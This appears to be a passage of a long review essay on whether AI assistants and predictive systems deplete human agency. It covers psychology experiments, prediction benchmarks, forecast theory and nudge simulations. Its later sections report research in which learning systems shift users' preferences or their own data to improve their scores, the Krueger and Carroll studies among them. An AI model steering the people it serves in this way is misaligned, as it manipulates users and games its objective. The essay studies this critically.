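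Laying hens show that a need can outlast the means of satisfying it. Hens clean their feathers by bathing in dust, and many hens kept in bare wire cages still go through the motions. Thousands of years of domestication have not removed this motive, but having it does not get caged hens any dust. The European Union banned such cages in 2012, but only because people had campaigned on the hens' behalf.

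The analogy is limited because farmers changed their animals partly by breeding, while the depletion argument is about how experience changes people within a lifetime. Unlike hens, people can also compare their lives with those of other people, complain and vote, provided they notice that something is missing.

### Feeling in control

Mitelut and colleagues also reply that people may not notice they are losing agency. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* distinguishes the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's actions, from actually causing them. It argues that evolution gave people the feeling "only as a proxy for real-world agency". The proxy worked for most of human history because what people intended was usually good for them. AI systems could weaken that link, leaving people with less and less control while they feel as much in control as ever.

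Psychologists have two main accounts of where the feeling of agency comes from. In the comparator account, the brain predicts the result of each movement as it sends the command to the muscles. If the result matches the prediction, the person feels that she caused it. Such predictions would help explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves. In 1999, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert had participants use their left hand to control a robot that stroked their right palm with foam. The stroke tickled more when the robot delayed it by a fifth of a second, presumably because it arrived later than the brain expected.

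Later work suggests that people's sense of agency depends on more than whether results match their commands. In 2015, Wen Wen and colleagues asked people to steer a dot to a target by pressing keys. In some trials the computer ignored key presses that would have sent the dot the wrong way. Participants reported feeling more in control in these trials, even though the computer carried out fewer of their commands. They seem to have judged their control partly by how well the task was going. A system that reliably gets people what they want could therefore strengthen their sense of agency while doing more of the work itself.

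The other account is the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation. He argued that people infer that they caused an action if they thought of it just beforehand, the thought fits the action and no other cause is obvious. To test this, Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people move a cursor together over a screen full of small pictures, stopping every half minute or so. One of them secretly worked for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop at a particular picture, such as a swan. If the other person had heard the word "swan" through headphones a few seconds earlier, she was more likely to say that she had meant to stop there. Hearing the word half a minute before the stop, or just after it, had less effect.

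Wegner concluded that the experience of conscious will is an illusion in general, and many philosophers objected. Laboratory experiments can fool people's eyes too, but that doesn't mean people can't see. The participants had also been moving the cursor themselves, so their claim to have helped stop it wasn't absurd. In 2009, James Moore, Wegner and Patrick Haggard found that outside cues influenced people more when a device moved their finger than when they moved it themselves. Many researchers now combine the two accounts. They think the brain weighs several cues, including its own motor signals, and relies more on the others when those signals are weak.

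This should reassure anyone worried that people will lose track of who is moving their hands, but it is less reassuring about an app that limits their choices. When the woman taps on noodles, she correctly feels that she made the tap, but she gets no comparable feeling about the forty restaurants that the app left off her screen. To find out about those, she would have to look at a friend's phone or walk down the street. The experiments show that the immediate feeling of control is a poor warning of lost options. But they concern actions that last seconds, so they can't show that people are unable to discover a slow loss of options by thinking about their lives.

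### When people push back

People sometimes resist losing a freedom. In 1966 Jack Brehm proposed that when something threatens a freedom people believe they have, they become motivated to restore it and want the threatened option more, which he called reactance. In the early 1970s, the Miami area banned detergents that contained phosphates. Michael Mazis and colleagues found that people in Miami then rated these detergents as more effective than did people in Tampa, where shops still sold them. Losing an option can therefore make people value it more, rather than less as in the fable of the fox and the grapes.

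Advice can also provoke reactance. In 2004, Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann reported experiments in which people received unsolicited product recommendations from experts or software. When a recommendation contradicted their first impression, some people deliberately chose against it.

In 2012, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons tested when people resist a restriction and when they come to accept it. They told some participants that a lower speed limit was definitely coming, and others that it was likely but might still fail. Compared with a comparison group, those who thought it might fail disliked it more, while those who thought it was certain liked it more. This suggests that people resist a restriction mainly while they think they might escape it. People may therefore resist a technology less simply because it seems inevitable.

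People also seem to value choosing for its own sake. In 2017, Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot let participants either make a series of choices for money or delegate them to an adviser. Participants kept more choices than was good for their earnings, even allowing for overconfidence, and they seemed to know this reduced their earnings. Other animals may share this preference. In 1980, Charles Catania and Terje Sagvolden reported that pigeons preferred a situation with several keys to peck over one with a single key, although the food was the same.

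This is some evidence against the claim that people will gradually hand over their decisions. But the preference seems to be for choosing, and trivial choices could satisfy it. If an app offers the woman three kinds of noodles every evening, she chooses as often as before, even if she has lost most of the options she used to care about.

### Passivity as the default

Resistance also depends on people believing that what they do makes a difference. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs in harnesses. Some dogs could stop the shocks by pressing a panel with their heads. Each had a partner that received the same shocks but could not stop them. The next day, the researchers put the dogs in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the shocks usually jumped. Most of their partners failed to escape, and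 many lay down and whined. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, and the effect became known as learned helplessness.

In 2016, after decades of further research, much of it Maier's work on rat brains, the two reversed this explanation. They now think that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged distress, and that animals instead learn that they have control. Long bouts of shock activate cells in the brainstem that suppress attempts to escape. If a rat can stop the shocks, a circuit in its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. When researchers disabled that part of the cortex, rats that had been able to stop the shocks were later as passive as rats that hadn't.

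If the revision applies to people, they don't resist automatically but need evidence that their actions matter before they will fight back. A system that arranges everything for them may give them little such evidence. In the same research, rats that had once been able to stop shocks stayed active a week later when they received shocks they couldn't stop. Practice at controlling things may protect people in a similar way, which would be a reason to worry more about children who grow up with predictive systems than about adults who first encounter them at forty.

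But electric shocks are a poor model of a delivery app, because the app brings people things they like. There is less research on what happens when good things arrive regardless of what one does. In 1972, Lowell Engberg and colleagues reported that pigeons that had received free food were slower to learn to peck a key than pigeons that had worked for theirs. The researchers tentatively called this "learned laziness", and critics soon offered simpler explanations.

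### Influence that people welcome

The restrictions that provoke reactance tend to be visible, unwelcome and open to challenge. Much of what a predictive system does lacks at least one of these features. For example, people rarely see which options a recommendation system has left out, so they have nothing to object to.

Telling people about the influence may not be enough either. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people a form about the end-of-life medical care they would want, with one answer already selected. People tended to keep that answer. The researchers told some participants about this at the start, and told others afterward and let them choose again. The preselected answer still influenced both groups, and most people apparently didn't mind being steered on a serious matter.

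People may also welcome an influence because it helps them. Iyengar and Lepper's Asian American participants were most motivated when someone they trusted had made the decision. If people come to trust an AI system in that way, self-determination theory gives no reason to expect them to resist its choices, and they may even be acting autonomously by the theory's definition. People may likewise welcome the influence of companion chatbots, which a later section discusses, because the chatbots help meet their need for relatedness.

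Mitelut and colleagues are therefore probably right that innate needs don't guarantee a minimum level of agency, although they seem to make some losses painful and some kinds of control hard to sustain. This protection works best against a system that serves people badly. Fitzsimons and Lehmann's participants rebelled when a recommendation contradicted what they already thought, and a system that predicts people accurately will contradict them less often.

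## How well human choices can be predicted, and what prediction costs

If people resist accurate systems less, the accuracy of such systems matters. We have to compare each accuracy figure with that of a simple guess. If the woman with the delivery app orders noodles on six evenings out of ten, a program that always guesses noodles will be right 60 per cent of the time. How far ahead a system predicts also matters.

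### Survey answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can answer for a particular person. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers gave the model what they had learned about each person and had it answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey as that person would. Participants took the survey themselves after the interview and again two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

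| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, race and politics scored only about one point higher than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed two-thirds of the gap between that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers. That is a lot to know about an individual, but some of it was easy to know because the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four more in ten.

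The simulations did much worse when money was at stake. In five economic games, participants made choices such as whether to share money with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for every person would have given an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. People's descriptions of themselves may be more useful for predicting their opinions than their actions.

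In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, on a measure where 1 is perfect and an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. But random answers scored 0.629, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and one given only demographics scored 0.746. The twins were somewhat better at predicting which people would give higher answers than others, but the average correlation was still only 0.20.

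Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed these results and three other datasets, and in all four the language model did worse than predicting the average answer for everyone. Most of the variation around that average was not noise. When people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, about 61 per cent of it was stable, but the model accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation. Giving the model a longer description of the person, or using a different model, helped little. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes that a low average error on personality questionnaires doesn't show that a model has captured the individual.

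These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, but the studies covered different subjects. Many General Social Survey questions are about politics, religion and confidence in institutions, which people also talk about in interviews. In the data that Ahn and colleagues examined, the model also predicted which policies people supported much better than it predicted their other answers. Language models seem to predict individuals fairly well on subjects close to what those people have already told them, and poorly on other subjects.

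### The next choice in an experiment

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur uses everything a participant has done so far to predict her next response, which is usually only seconds away.

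The researchers scored each model by the probability it had given to what the participant then did, with higher probabilities producing lower scores. Centaur averaged 0.44, specialised psychological models 0.56, and the language model before training 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 57 and 56 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent in an experiment with two options, and less in the experiments that had more.

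Good scores of this kind can be misleading. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, describe a task in which people choose between two slot machines. One pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, then the other does. The rule "same as last time" predicts most people well because they seldom switch. But if the rule plays the game itself, it never switches, even after the other machine starts paying out more often. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted people's next choices well, but in some runs where it had to build on its own earlier choices, it stayed with the machine that now paid out less often.

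But models like Centaur do more than copy the last choice. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data, then hid what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, leaving only their choices. The models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned. With nothing hidden, models of very different sizes predicted familiar experiments about equally well, which may mean that little else in those experiments was predictable. The models did worse on new experiments, where the larger ones had a clear advantage.

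The rare switches matter more to the depletion argument than the many repetitions. A prediction that the woman will choose noodles again will be right on most evenings but wrong on the evening she decides she is tired of them. A system can predict her habits very well without being able to predict when she will change her mind.

### Months and years ahead

Everyday behaviour is harder to predict than choices in an experiment. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They gave language models a user's profile, history and something to respond to, such as a video, and had them predict what the user would do. Most models had F1 scores below 40 per cent on actions such as liking or sharing. For likes, F1 reflects both how many of the real likes a model finds and how many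 of its predicted likes are real. Plain accuracy would overstate performance, because if most videos get no like, a model that never predicts one will usually be right.

The models also predicted too much activity and made users too similar to one another. But they were general-purpose language models, not the platform's own recommendation system, which can learn from the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people, so the result is weak evidence of how well Kuaishou itself can predict its users.

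Forecasts of how people's lives will turn out have been much weaker. In 2020, Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on about 4,200 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was fifteen, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had thousands of variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The best models explained about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and in material hardship and about 5 per cent in the other four, and a simple model with four variables did almost as well.

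The challenge predates today's language models, which might do better with richer records. But no method can use information that the records don't contain, such as whether a teacher will take an interest in a child two years later. This is only partly reassuring, because a technology can change a person's life without foreseeing it. An app that influences what the woman eats for dinner each evening only needs to predict her choice that evening.

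### Reading a decision from the brain

Mitelut and colleagues suggest that brain recordings could eventually reveal a decision before the person is aware of it. They extrapolate that by 2050 researchers may be able to record 0.1 to 1 per cent of the neurons in a person's cortex.

In the 1960s, researchers found that electrical activity over the brain's movement areas builds up before a voluntary movement, and they called this buildup the readiness potential. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues had people move a hand whenever they felt like it and report when they first felt the urge. The readiness potential began about half a second before the movement, but the reported urge came only about a fifth of a second before it. Many people concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding.

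In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people who pressed a left or right button whenever they liked. From patterns of brain activity, a computer program could predict which button they would press up to about seven seconds before they were aware of deciding. It was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. But people are bad at choosing at random, and in 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program could do about as well from a person's previous button presses alone.

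The readiness potential may not show an early decision either. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene suggested in 2012 that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that someone with no reason to move at a particular time moves when the activity happens to cross a threshold. Researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average them. This selects times when the activity was high, so the average shows a rise before movement, but it leaves out many similar rises that no movement followed.

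To test this, Schurger and colleagues had people move as soon as they heard a click. Before the fastest responses, brain activity had already drifted toward a readiness potential, even though people couldn't predict when a click would come. This fits their account, though researchers still disagree about how to interpret the signal.

If Schurger and colleagues are right, recording more neurons may not help predict a movement much earlier, because a person may not yet have decided seconds before moving. Pressing a button for no reason is also a poor model of choosing a career or keeping a promise, which people do for reasons they may think about for months.

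### The 30 per cent test

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* proposes a test for human agency, inspired by Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that a system "can be said to preempt human agency" if it can predict a person's future choices well enough, for example with more than 30 per cent accuracy. The figure is only an example, but it illustrates the problem with any fixed threshold.

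With four equally likely options, random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time, so 30 per cent is barely better than chance. A coin toss between two options is right 50 per cent of the time, and random guessing on the General Social Survey questions is right 35 per cent of the time, so both pass the 30 per cent test. But if the woman chooses among forty restaurants and has no favourites, random guessing is right 2.5 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent would be impressive.

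A better test would measure how much of the remaining uncertainty a system removes:

skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

The baseline here is the accuracy of the best simple rule, in per cent. The program that always guesses noodles has a skill of zero. Soon's program has a skill of (60 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 20 per cent, compared with a coin toss, but almost no skill compared with a program that uses previous button presses. The best-informed simulation that did not learn from other participants' answers was 72.8 per cent accurate, which gives it a skill of about 33 per cent compared with always guessing the most common answer.

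Even this version could miss a system that affects many people. Suppose 2 per cent of an app's users would buy a meal subscription if they saw an offer. The app sends the offer to 100,000 people it predicts will buy, and 3 per cent of them do. The prediction was wrong for 97,000 people, but it led to 3,000 sales instead of the 2,000 expected from users chosen at random. The forecast would look useless if judged by its accuracy, yet the company would pay for it. Low accuracy for individuals therefore does not prove that a system has little influence over a population.

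### Being predictable and being free

To "preempt" someone can mean to know what she will do or to act before she does it, and only acting takes anything away from her. A friend who has eaten with her for years may know that she will order noodles, but she can still surprise the friend by ordering curry.

Predictability can be a sign that someone's values are strong. Anyone who knows that the woman objects to meat can predict with near certainty that she won't order the beef. If she stopped caring and picked dishes at random, she would be harder to predict but would have lost something she valued. If we judged predictable people to be less free, we would be wrongly judging her less free for acting on her values.

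A 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt helps separate the forecast from the power to act on it. A man called Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him do it, perhaps by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible for what he did, even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

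Suppose that Black can still predict Jones but can no longer step in. Jones can do otherwise again, so the prediction alone didn't remove his alternatives. If Black instead keeps his power to step in but can't predict Jones, he has to interfere every time to be sure of getting his way, and Jones would probably notice. Prediction lets Black interfere only on the rare occasions when Jones would disobey, so his control takes little effort and is hard to see.

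Critics have objected that Black could be sure what Jones will decide only if an early sign guaranteed it, and then the decision would already be settled. Real predictive systems have no such guarantee. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time would miss some of the cases where it needed to step in.

Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, and someone can be responsible for a choice without being politically free. For Pettit, Jones is unfree because Black has power over him that he can't control, just as a slave is unfree under a kind master. On this view, the app could make the woman less free even if it never hid a restaurant from her, as long as it could hide one at any time and she had no practical way to object or order elsewhere. Her friend has the same forecast but doesn't have that power over her.

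Mitelut and colleagues take the term "non-domination" from Pettit, but they explain it as having several valuable goals to choose from, and their formula adds up the available goals. If every restaurant is on the woman's screen today, the formula shows no loss, even if the company lists them all only because it finds that convenient. Pettit's idea would lead to different safeguards, such as rival apps, a right to see how the ranking works and a regulator who can overrule it.

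### Forecasts that people hear about

Jones doesn't know what Black has predicted. If he did, he might do the opposite out of spite, but people can't always defeat a forecast by reacting to it. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people change their behaviour because of it.

Suppose that 70 per cent of a town would order noodles tonight if nobody published a forecast. People dislike waiting, so a forecast of high demand puts some of them off. If the app announces that *x* per cent will order noodles, the share who do so is:

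actual = 90 − 0.5 × x

The forecaster has to allow in advance for how people will react to the forecast. If the app publishes a forecast that 70 per cent of people will order noodles, only 55 per cent do and the forecast is wrong, but if it publishes a forecast of 60 per cent, 60 per cent do.

Grunberg and Modigliani's proof relies on two conditions. The outcome has to stay within fixed limits, as a percentage does, and a small change in the forecast can't cause a sudden jump in behaviour. If both hold, at least one forecast will come true when published. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

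One stubborn person can violate the second condition. If the woman orders curry whenever the app predicts noodles, and noodles whenever it predicts curry, any definite forecast it shows her will be wrong. The app could announce a 50 per cent chance of each, and she might then toss a coin, which would make the forecast correct but useless. But she can defy a forecast only if she knows what it is, and the app can keep it private, as most commercial predictions are.

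Publishing a forecast can also give the publisher power over the outcome. Suppose that 20 per cent of a town will go to choir practice whatever happens, another 60 per cent will go only if they expect a crowd, and the rest never go. Forecasts of 20 per cent and 80 per cent would both come true, because the first would keep the middle group at home and the second would bring them out. The publisher can therefore decide whether the town has a thriving choir without saying anything false.

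An accurate forecast may therefore have changed what people do. Judging a predictive system by its accuracy would not reveal this, because the score would be equally good either way. In the choir example, people's expectations change but their preferences don't. The effects could be larger if forecasts also changed what people wanted over many rounds.

### When prediction threatens values

Much of the appeal of AI assistants is that they act on forecasts. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) describes assistants that "intercept" a person's initiatives by anticipating what she would do and doing it for her. An assistant might book a restaurant or draft a reply before she has thought of doing so. The paper cites a definition under which an assistant should avoid surprising its user, so that she can recognise its actions as ones she might have taken herself.

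This could save her a lot of time and distraction, but it could also remove the moments in which she might have changed her mind. If people find out what they value partly by trying things and noticing whether they are bored, an assistant that keeps to what she would normally do gives her fewer chances to find out. The worry is plausible, but Schiller and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and no measurements. Designers could also have an assistant suggest something unfamiliar now and then.

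Mitelut and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems will come to favour predictable people. A system can improve its forecasts by learning more about a person or by making her easier to predict. They argue that working out how each action affects many people's long-term agency takes a great deal of computation, so systems that seek approval will tend to offer solutions that simplify people's goals. This could happen if a system's score depends on approval or accuracy and it can influence the people it predicts. Prediction alone wouldn't cause it, because a forecaster with no influence over what it predicts, such as a weather service, can't make its subject more predictable.

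For prediction to threaten the woman's values, someone has to act on it, and it must be hard for her to notice the influence, object to it or leave. The influence also has to change the standards by which she judges her dinners, not just what she eats that evening, and leave her with fewer or poorer standards. Accurate predictions could make such influence easier to exert and harder to detect, but they aren't necessary. If one app handled every order in town and showed everyone the same five restaurants, people might forget that they had ever liked anything else, even if the app never predicted anyone's choices.

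## How small repeated nudges add up

An app that only slightly influences each of a person's choices might still have a large effect after ten thousand of them. Mitelut and colleagues tried to show this with simulations in which an AI system repeatedly gives the same tiny nudge. The result depends heavily on what happens to the person's values between nudges.

### Four equally good options

The simulated person chooses repeatedly among four options. One gives a reward of 1 every time, and the others give larger rewards less often, so all four have the same average reward in the long run. In the simplest run, a learner estimates which option is best from the rewards of 10,000 random choices.

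| Reward | Chance of getting it | Average per choice | How often the learner ranks it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 18% |

The learner uses temporal-difference learning, which here means that after each reward it moves its estimate part of the way towards that reward. Suppose it moves a tenth of the way. If it values the last option at 1 and then wins 100, its estimate jumps to 10.9, and about 23 misses in a row bring it back down to 1. Since a win comes only once in a hundred tries, the learner undervalues this option most of the time and greatly overvalues it just after a win.

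In the next run, the options' values drift at random, representing gradual changes in a person's life, and all four options stay in use. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI system that has perfect information about the person's values and no goals of its own. It suggests whichever option is currently best, and each suggestion raises that option's value by 1/200 of the size of the random influence. According to *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, the person almost always chooses the same option within 10,000 rounds.

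The person also earns much more reward than she would without the AI, because the suggested option has become more valuable. Mitelut and colleagues warn that anyone who judged the system by her rewards would call it a success. But the source of those rewards also makes it less clear that she has lost any values, since, as they describe the run, the AI raises the value of one option without lowering the others. Her choices have narrowed, but she may still like the other options as much as ever, like someone who stops going to three decent restaurants because a fourth has hired a brilliant chef.

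Other researchers had suggested keeping recommendation systems from polarising their users by freezing the system's knowledge of what people valued at the start, so that it doesn't take account of later changes. Mitelut and colleagues also tried this. Their full manuscript claims that it partly prevents the loss, while the summary in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* calls the results similar. Either way, freezing doesn't fully prevent the loss, presumably because the AI still makes a suggestion every round and each suggestion still adds value.

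### Why a tiny push can win

A much simpler model illustrates how this might happen. Suppose an option's value moves up or down at random each round, typically by 1, and the AI adds 0.005 each round, 1/200 as much. The random steps partly cancel out, so after *n* rounds they have typically moved the value by about √*n*. The nudges all go the same way, so they add up to 0.005 × *n*. After 10,000 rounds, the random steps have typically moved the value by about 100, and the nudges have added 50. After 40,000 rounds, both effects are about 200, and from then on the nudges' effect is typically larger.

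Now add a restoring force that moves the value back towards its starting point by a thousandth of the distance each round:

new value = old value − 0.001 × (old value − start) + 0.005 + random step

The further the nudge moves the value, the harder the restoring force pulls it back. The two balance at a distance of 0.005 / 0.001 = 5, and continued nudging moves the value no further. The noise also stops growing, at about 1 / √(2 × 0.001), or 22, so a shift of 5 would be hard to notice in any one person.

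| Rounds | Noise, no restoring force | Nudge, no restoring force | Noise, with restoring force | Nudge, with restoring force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 5 | 21 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 22 | 5 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 200 | 22 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 22 | 5 |

The restoring force also determines whether one option can take a permanent lead. Suppose the AI always nudges towards whichever of two options is ahead. With random drift alone, the other option will eventually catch up. With the nudge and no restoring force, the chance that it ever catches up is about *e* to the power of (−0.005 × the lead). That is 37 per cent for a lead of 200 and 5 per cent for a lead of 600, so one option eventually takes a permanent lead. With the restoring force, leads that large almost never develop, and the lead keeps switching between the two options.

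### What kept the random drift small?

This arithmetic makes the published result puzzling. Without a restoring force, the noise over 10,000 rounds adds up to twice as much as the nudge, so random drift alone should have pushed the four options far apart and left one well ahead at the end of most runs. Yet in the simulation all four options survived the random drift, and a much weaker nudge eliminated three of them.

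Smaller random steps wouldn't explain this. Mitelut and colleagues set the size of the nudge relative to the noise, so if the noise is too small to separate the options in 10,000 rounds, a nudge with half the total effect should be too small as well. The simulation is more complicated than the model, and some of the difference may come from how the simulated person learns and chooses.

Another possibility is that the random changes vary around a fixed level, while the nudges accumulate. The simulation would then pull values back after random changes but not after the AI's nudges, which would largely guarantee the result. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* says only that the values "drift randomly to reflect gradual changes", which doesn't explain why the drift stayed small.

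### Whether anything pulls values back

If nothing in the simulation pulls values back after a nudge, it assumes that biology sets no limit on depletion, which is the point in dispute. It can usefully show what would happen to people without such a limit, but it can't show that real people are like that.

Mitelut and colleagues' results support this reading. In one run they put a hard boundary on how far the values could move, and the options survived. So a weak nudge can deplete the options only if it has room to accumulate. In the illustrative model, the boundary has to be fairly tight to prevent this. The nudge makes a value about 1.2 times as likely to be at the top of its range as at the bottom if the range is 20, and about 150 times as likely if the range is 500.

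A hard boundary reasonably describes hunger and sleep in real people, and perhaps sexual orientation. There is no good evidence of one for a love of music or a commitment to honesty, so the run with the boundary is too optimistic about most values. But a run with no restoring force is too pessimistic, because migrants' values and kibbutz parents' family ties showed signs of one. The most informative runs would include a weak restoring force and vary its strength.

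A restoring force doesn't necessarily protect people. A force of 0.001 per round takes about 700 rounds to halve a displacement, or nearly two years if each round is one dinner. If a feed instead delivers 100 rounds a day, each with the same nudge and noise as before, and the person still recovers at the same rate per day, the effect of the nudge settles at 500 and that of the noise at about 224. The AI's nudge now outweighs the noise. Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for a real value, so we can't say which case is closer to the truth.

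A shift that is too small to notice in one person can also matter across a society. If a system moved a million people by 5 in the same direction, their random variation would almost cancel out and the average would move by 5. The simulated AI doesn't push everyone in the same direction, because it promotes each person's own favourite, but a platform that promoted whatever earned it the most money might.

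### Forecasts that learn from their own effects

Machine-learning researchers have a separate theory of systems that influence the people they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a company trains a model, people respond to it, and the company retrains the model on their responses. The model is *performatively stable* if it is the best predictor of the behaviour it causes, so that retraining returns the same model. A stable model resembles Grunberg and Modigliani's public forecast, which comes true because the forecaster has allowed for people's reactions.

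Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin, but noodle orders work as an example too. Suppose 60 per cent of a group would order noodles if the app forecast 50 per cent, and each 10-point rise in the forecast persuades another 3 per cent of the group to order them. The app forecasts 60 per cent, and 63 per cent order noodles. It retrains and forecasts 63 per cent, and 63.9 per cent order them. After more rounds, the forecast and the share ordering noodles both settle at about 64.3 per cent, so the app has changed what people eat, but only slightly.

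However, if the app is scored on its average squared error, a forecast of 75 per cent scores best, better than the stable forecast, although only 67.5 per cent of the group will then order noodles. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate as an estimate of the group's behaviour, but it also makes each person's choice more predictable, which reduces the average squared error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish these two mechanisms as learning and steering. They also review a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions, called performative power. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that firms with a lot of this power can steer populations towards more profitable outcomes.

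Repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, mainly that a small change in the model doesn't cause a large change in behaviour. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends a similar result to any learning method that, averaged over many rounds, eventually does about as well as the best fixed model would have done. But a stable model may still have changed how people behave. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a system can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no feasible test can distinguish from the truth.

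These results offer limited reassurance that the feedback settles down instead of running away, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same behaviour, whether people have lived with it for a day or for ten years. This rules out the gradual accumulation that worries Mitelut and colleagues. The simulation makes nearly the opposite assumption, that influence never fades. Neither the theory nor the simulation shows how real people respond over time.

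### When changing people improves the score

The app would get a better score by exaggerating its forecast, but a learning system might never discover this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a system would discover such an incentive in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes, for example by changing what its users like. An incentive to cause such a change is "hidden" if the system doesn't act on it, perhaps because its training ignores later effects.

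In one test, a learner has to predict two random numbers that both average zero. The most accurate prediction for each is zero, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Suppose both numbers typically differ from zero by 1. Predicting zero for both then gives a total squared error of about 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes about 1 from the error on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25.

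Ordinary learners, which adjusted only to their current error, didn't cheat. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Now the learners often cheated, even though the scoring hadn't changed. Any learner that happened to predict above 0.5 made its future task easier, so it scored better and was copied more often. A company that tries out several versions of a recommendation system for a month and keeps the most successful one selects in a similar way. It could end up with the version that changes its users most, without anyone intending this.

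Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users' interests shift with what they read. Systems selected in this way changed those interests earlier, faster and by more, and they changed the user base more even when they performed no better. The researchers emphasise that they built the shift into the simulation, so the result is evidence that selection can amplify an existing influence on users, but not that real readers are so easily influenced.

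The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

### Simulated recommenders, earlier and later

Recommendations can reduce variety even if nobody's tastes change. In 2018, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated users with fixed tastes and a system that learned from choices it had already influenced. The users came to behave more alike and were often worse off.

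In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes changed in response to recommendations. Systems that aimed for long-term engagement had an incentive to shift those tastes, and some did. The researchers reduced the effect by penalising shifts away from how the users' tastes would have developed without the system, and the simulated users remained engaged. Outside a simulation, it is much harder to know how someone's tastes would have developed.

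Carroll et al. (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the concern from recommenders to AI alignment in general, arguing that current alignment techniques may lead systems to influence people's future preferences to make them easier to satisfy. One way to limit this is to have a system optimise less far ahead. If an app is scored only on tonight's order, changing what the woman will want next year doesn't improve its score. But the tests with copied learners suggest that a company could bring the longer horizon back by selecting among such apps by their yearly results.

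A Google DeepMind simulation in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes several of the forces that Mitelut and colleagues apparently left out. It models 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. People's values vary at random, and also move towards their friends' values and whatever suits their changing circumstances. Each assistant pulls its user towards its estimate of her values, which is a running average of her past values.

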